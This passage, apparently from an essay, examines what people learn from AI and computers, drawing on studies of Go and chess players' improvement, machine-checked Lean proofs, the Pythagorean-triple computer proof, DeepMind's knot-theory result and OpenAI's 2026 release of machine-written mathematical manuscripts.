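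The researchers describe the win rates and continuations as the program's reasoning processes, which is generous, because a win rate of 54% doesn't give a reason for a move. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) point out in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* that such programs don't explain why one choice is better than another. They quote Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player in 2020, who said his new way of learning was to make sense of the win rate for each move. He had to work out the reasons himself, as did the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's continuations.

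Choi and colleagues examined 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals from 2015 to 2019, mainly each player's first 15 moves in a game. They dated the change to February 2017, when an update made Leela, an earlier program, the first publicly available one stronger than the best human player. Before the update, players gave up an average of 2.47 points per move. Afterwards they gave up about 0.76 points less, an improvement of roughly 30%. In an analysis that allows for trends, the gain was only about 0.2 points in the first three months but grew over the following years. This fits the 2021 finding that most of the improvement came after Leela Zero's release.

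Players also more often chose the move the program rated highest, so at least some of the gain probably came from copying. But they made fewer serious errors too (moves that lost 10 points or more).

Choi and colleagues had no record of who used the programs, so they compared players under 27 with older players, whom they expected to use the programs less. The two groups' scores had followed similar paths before the update. Afterwards, the younger players improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than the older ones. A change that helped everyone equally can't explain this difference. But younger players may learn faster, whether from a program or from colleagues who use one.

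All three studies judge people by a program's evaluations. Choi and colleagues used Leela Zero, which many of the players had studied, so scores could have improved partly because players had adopted its evaluations, including any mistaken ones. This matters less than it would with a weak program, because these programs beat every human player, and the 2023 study found a similar improvement with KataGo.

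### Practising against a chess computer

People learned from the first chess computers mostly by playing against them. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI*, studied what happened when these computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977. Players in the Soviet Union could hardly get one until 1989, partly because a Western trade embargo kept out the microchips. The researchers could therefore study two changes, first when only Western players gained access and later when Soviet players caught up.

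In an analysis of about 20,000 players and more than 500,000 tournament games from 1970 to 2000, access to chess computers raised a player's Elo rating by about 11 points. Against an opponent who originally had the same rating, that gain raises the player's expected score from 50% to 51.6%.

The figure is an average for all players in a region where computers were on sale, whether or not they had one. If half of them used one and the rest gained nothing, the users would have gained about 22 points on average.

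The comparison between regions rules out causes that affected both at once, such as advances in chess theory. Western and Soviet players also followed similar trends before 1977 and again after 1989. But in 1989 it also became easier for Soviet players to travel and to get foreign books, which might have helped them catch up even without computers.

Gaessler and Piezunka therefore looked for effects that only the computers should have. Early models made the same opening move every time they played White, so people usually took White themselves. Players improved more with White than with Black in tournaments, but the difference could be due to chance. Better evidence is that only players weaker than the best computer on sale that year benefited, since there is no obvious reason why freer travel would help only those players.

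The benefit was also larger in countries with few chess events per player, where human opponents were presumably harder to find. Players with access to computers entered fewer tournaments, which is consistent with computers replacing some of their practice with people.

The computers were imperfect replacements for human opponents, because players with access to them were worse at turning an opponent's serious mistake into a win. Gaessler and Piezunka attribute this to players getting less practice at punishing careless mistakes, which computers seldom make. Testing how well the program played would not have revealed this gap in their training.

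*Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (Ben-Moshe and Genesove, 2026) interprets recent results in classical chess as a sign that players of all levels adopted newer technology and that lower-rated players again gained more from it.

People learned from chess computers through examples and practice, like the apprentices Michie and Hayes-Michie described, without needing the computers to explain anything. Many probably could not say what they had learned.

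### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

In mathematics, a machine's knowledge can be completely explicit and still not teach people anything. A formal proof is a list of statements, each following from earlier ones by fixed rules. Lean is a language for writing such proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step, down to the basic assumptions of mathematics. The kernel checks only the finished proof, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a neural network wrote it.

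If the kernel works correctly, a proof that passes guarantees that the theorem follows from those assumptions, but not that the theorem, as written in Lean, means what its author intended. Fermat's last theorem, for example, is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Someone who forgets the word "positive" has written a false statement, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and the kernel would never accept a proof of it.

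A mistake in the other direction is more dangerous. Suppose a theorem begins "if n is odd and divisible by 4". No such number exists, so any conclusion follows, and the kernel will accept a proof of it. People therefore still have to read the statement and its definitions, even if they trust the machine with the proof.

Mathematicians mainly want a proof to show them why a theorem is true, rather than just guarantee that it is. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Their proof relied on a computer to check well over a thousand cases, and it caused a long controversy. William Thurston, a leading geometer, wrote in 1994 that the controversy came from people's desire to understand why the theorem was true and had little to do with doubts about whether it was.

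Writing a formal proof can help mathematicians understand why an argument works. In December 2020, the German mathematician Peter Scholze asked for help checking one of his theorems because he still had small doubts about the argument. A team led by Johan Commelin wrote the proof in Lean and completed it in 2022. Scholze said the work also taught him what made his argument succeed, which he had not understood when he asked for help. He learned this while people were working through the details and asking him about them, which nobody does if a model writes the formal proof alone.

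### A proof that nobody can read

A problem about whole numbers shows that people can be certain of an answer with little understanding of why it is true. A Pythagorean triple is a set of three whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5, where 3² + 4² = 5². The problem is whether someone can colour every whole number red or blue so that no triple is all one colour.

In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that the positive whole numbers cannot all be coloured red or blue without some three of the same colour satisfying a² + b² = c². The longest run starting from 1 that can be coloured without such a triple ends at 7,824.

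The first half is easy to check, because they found a colouring and anyone can test it against every triple. The second half has to exclude every colouring of 7,825 numbers, and the number of such colourings has more than 2,300 digits. A computer can exclude huge numbers of them at once. For example, if 3 and 4 are red, 5 has to be blue. If 12 is also blue, 13 has to be red, because 5² + 12² = 13². When a chain of such steps requires one number to be both red and blue, every colouring that includes those starting choices is impossible.

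The researchers divided the problem into about a million parts and solved them on a supercomputer in about two days. The full proof took up 200 terabytes. Reading it at 20 characters a second without stopping would take more than 300,000 years. Other researchers later checked it with a program they had formally proved correct, so there is very little reason to doubt the result.

Each step is simpler than a rule in MYCIN, and anyone could verify a few of them by hand. But the proof as a whole contains no idea that a person could use elsewhere. It doesn't explain what is special about 7,825, if anything is, and it gives little help with the obvious next problem, whether three colours would be enough. By the test of new cases, people who accept the theorem have learned almost nothing from the proof except that the theorem is true.

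Heule and his colleagues learned how to find the proof by dividing a large search so that computers could finish it, though they did not understand why the theorem holds. Others can apply the same method to new problems.

### A hint that led to a theorem

Alex Davies of DeepMind and colleagues used a machine very differently in work that *Nature* published in 2021. Their network helped mathematicians see where to look for new theorems, but it did not prove any.

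One of their two main examples concerned knots, which mathematicians treat as closed loops of string. To tell knots apart, mathematicians calculate numbers that stay the same however someone bends the string without cutting it. One is the signature, a whole number that can be worked out from a drawing of the knot. Others, such as volume, come from the geometry of the space around the knot. Mathematicians had studied both kinds for decades but knew of no direct link between the signature and the geometry.

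The work went in stages:

1. The researchers trained a network to predict the signature from a list of geometric measurements. It was right about 78% of the time, far more often than guessing would allow, so there was probably a link to find.
2. They calculated how strongly each measurement affected the prediction. Three mattered much more than the rest.
3. András Juhász and Marc Lackenby, mathematicians at the University of Oxford, combined the three into one new quantity, which they called the slope. They conjectured that it was close to twice the signature, within a margin that depended on the knot's volume.
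4. The researchers searched for exceptions and found some, so the conjecture was false.
5. The mathematicians added another measurement to the margin and proved the corrected version.

The theorem is

|2σ − slope| ≤ c × vol / inj³

where σ is the signature, vol is the volume and c is a fixed number. The last quantity, inj, is smaller for knots whose surrounding space has a very narrow part, and the theorem allows a wider margin for these.

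The mathematicians used the network to learn which measurements mattered, much as a heatmap marks part of a picture. They did not recover a formula from it, as Cranmer and colleagues did in physics. The network does not appear in the proof, so nobody had to trust it or translate its weights. Many of Baer and colleagues' volunteers could not find the rule when shown a heatmap, but Juhász and Lackenby already knew their subject well enough to turn a list of three measurements into a sensible conjecture, notice what was wrong with it and prove a better one.

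The computer scientist Ernest Davis argued in a review that conventional statistics would probably have been enough for the result on knots, without a neural network. He thought deep learning had contributed more to the other example, which concerned the symmetries of abstract structures. If he is right about the knots, the case is weaker evidence that neural networks are useful, but a pattern that a machine found in data still led the mathematicians to a theorem they could explain.

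Davies's work and the Pythagorean proof are well-known successes, and people choose such cases because they turned out well. One success shows that an approach can work, but not how often it fails or whether the mathematicians would have found the link later without help. Finding that out would require a list of problems chosen in advance, with every failure reported, and similar problems that mathematicians worked on without the machine. The field studies of Go and chess are less vivid, but they include players who gained nothing.

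### The manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. In September, the company had made a claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, based on the same model's work. OpenAI's announcement, "Sharing AI progress in mathematics", and a report by The Next Web describe manuscripts in several fields. One result concerns the zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers. Another is a proof of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, for one class of shapes.

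Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean. If Lean's kernel accepts a proof, its steps are sound, but someone who knows the field still has to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript. This is much less work than checking a proof. The other manuscripts come without Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that they could contain errors. Their results, even the most striking ones, remain unconfirmed until specialists have read them.

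It is too early to know what mathematicians will learn from the collection. As of 7 October, no outside mathematician appeared to have published an account of understanding something new because of it. Reading all the manuscripts, at a week each, would take one person almost 14 years. The team that wrote Scholze's proof in Lean could ask him why he took a particular step, but readers of these manuscripts can't ask the model because it isn't public.

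A Lean certificate does not show whether a proof contains ideas that people can use elsewhere. Some of the proofs may, but others may be closer to the Pythagorean proof, correct at every step but with no idea that a reader could apply to another problem.

Researchers could measure the difference with a version of the explanatory effect. They would give two groups of mathematicians the same theorem, tell both that Lean had confirmed it, and give only one group the manuscript. Both groups would then try to prove related results that the manuscript doesn't mention. If the group with the manuscript did no better, the manuscript would have given them nothing beyond knowing that the theorem is true.
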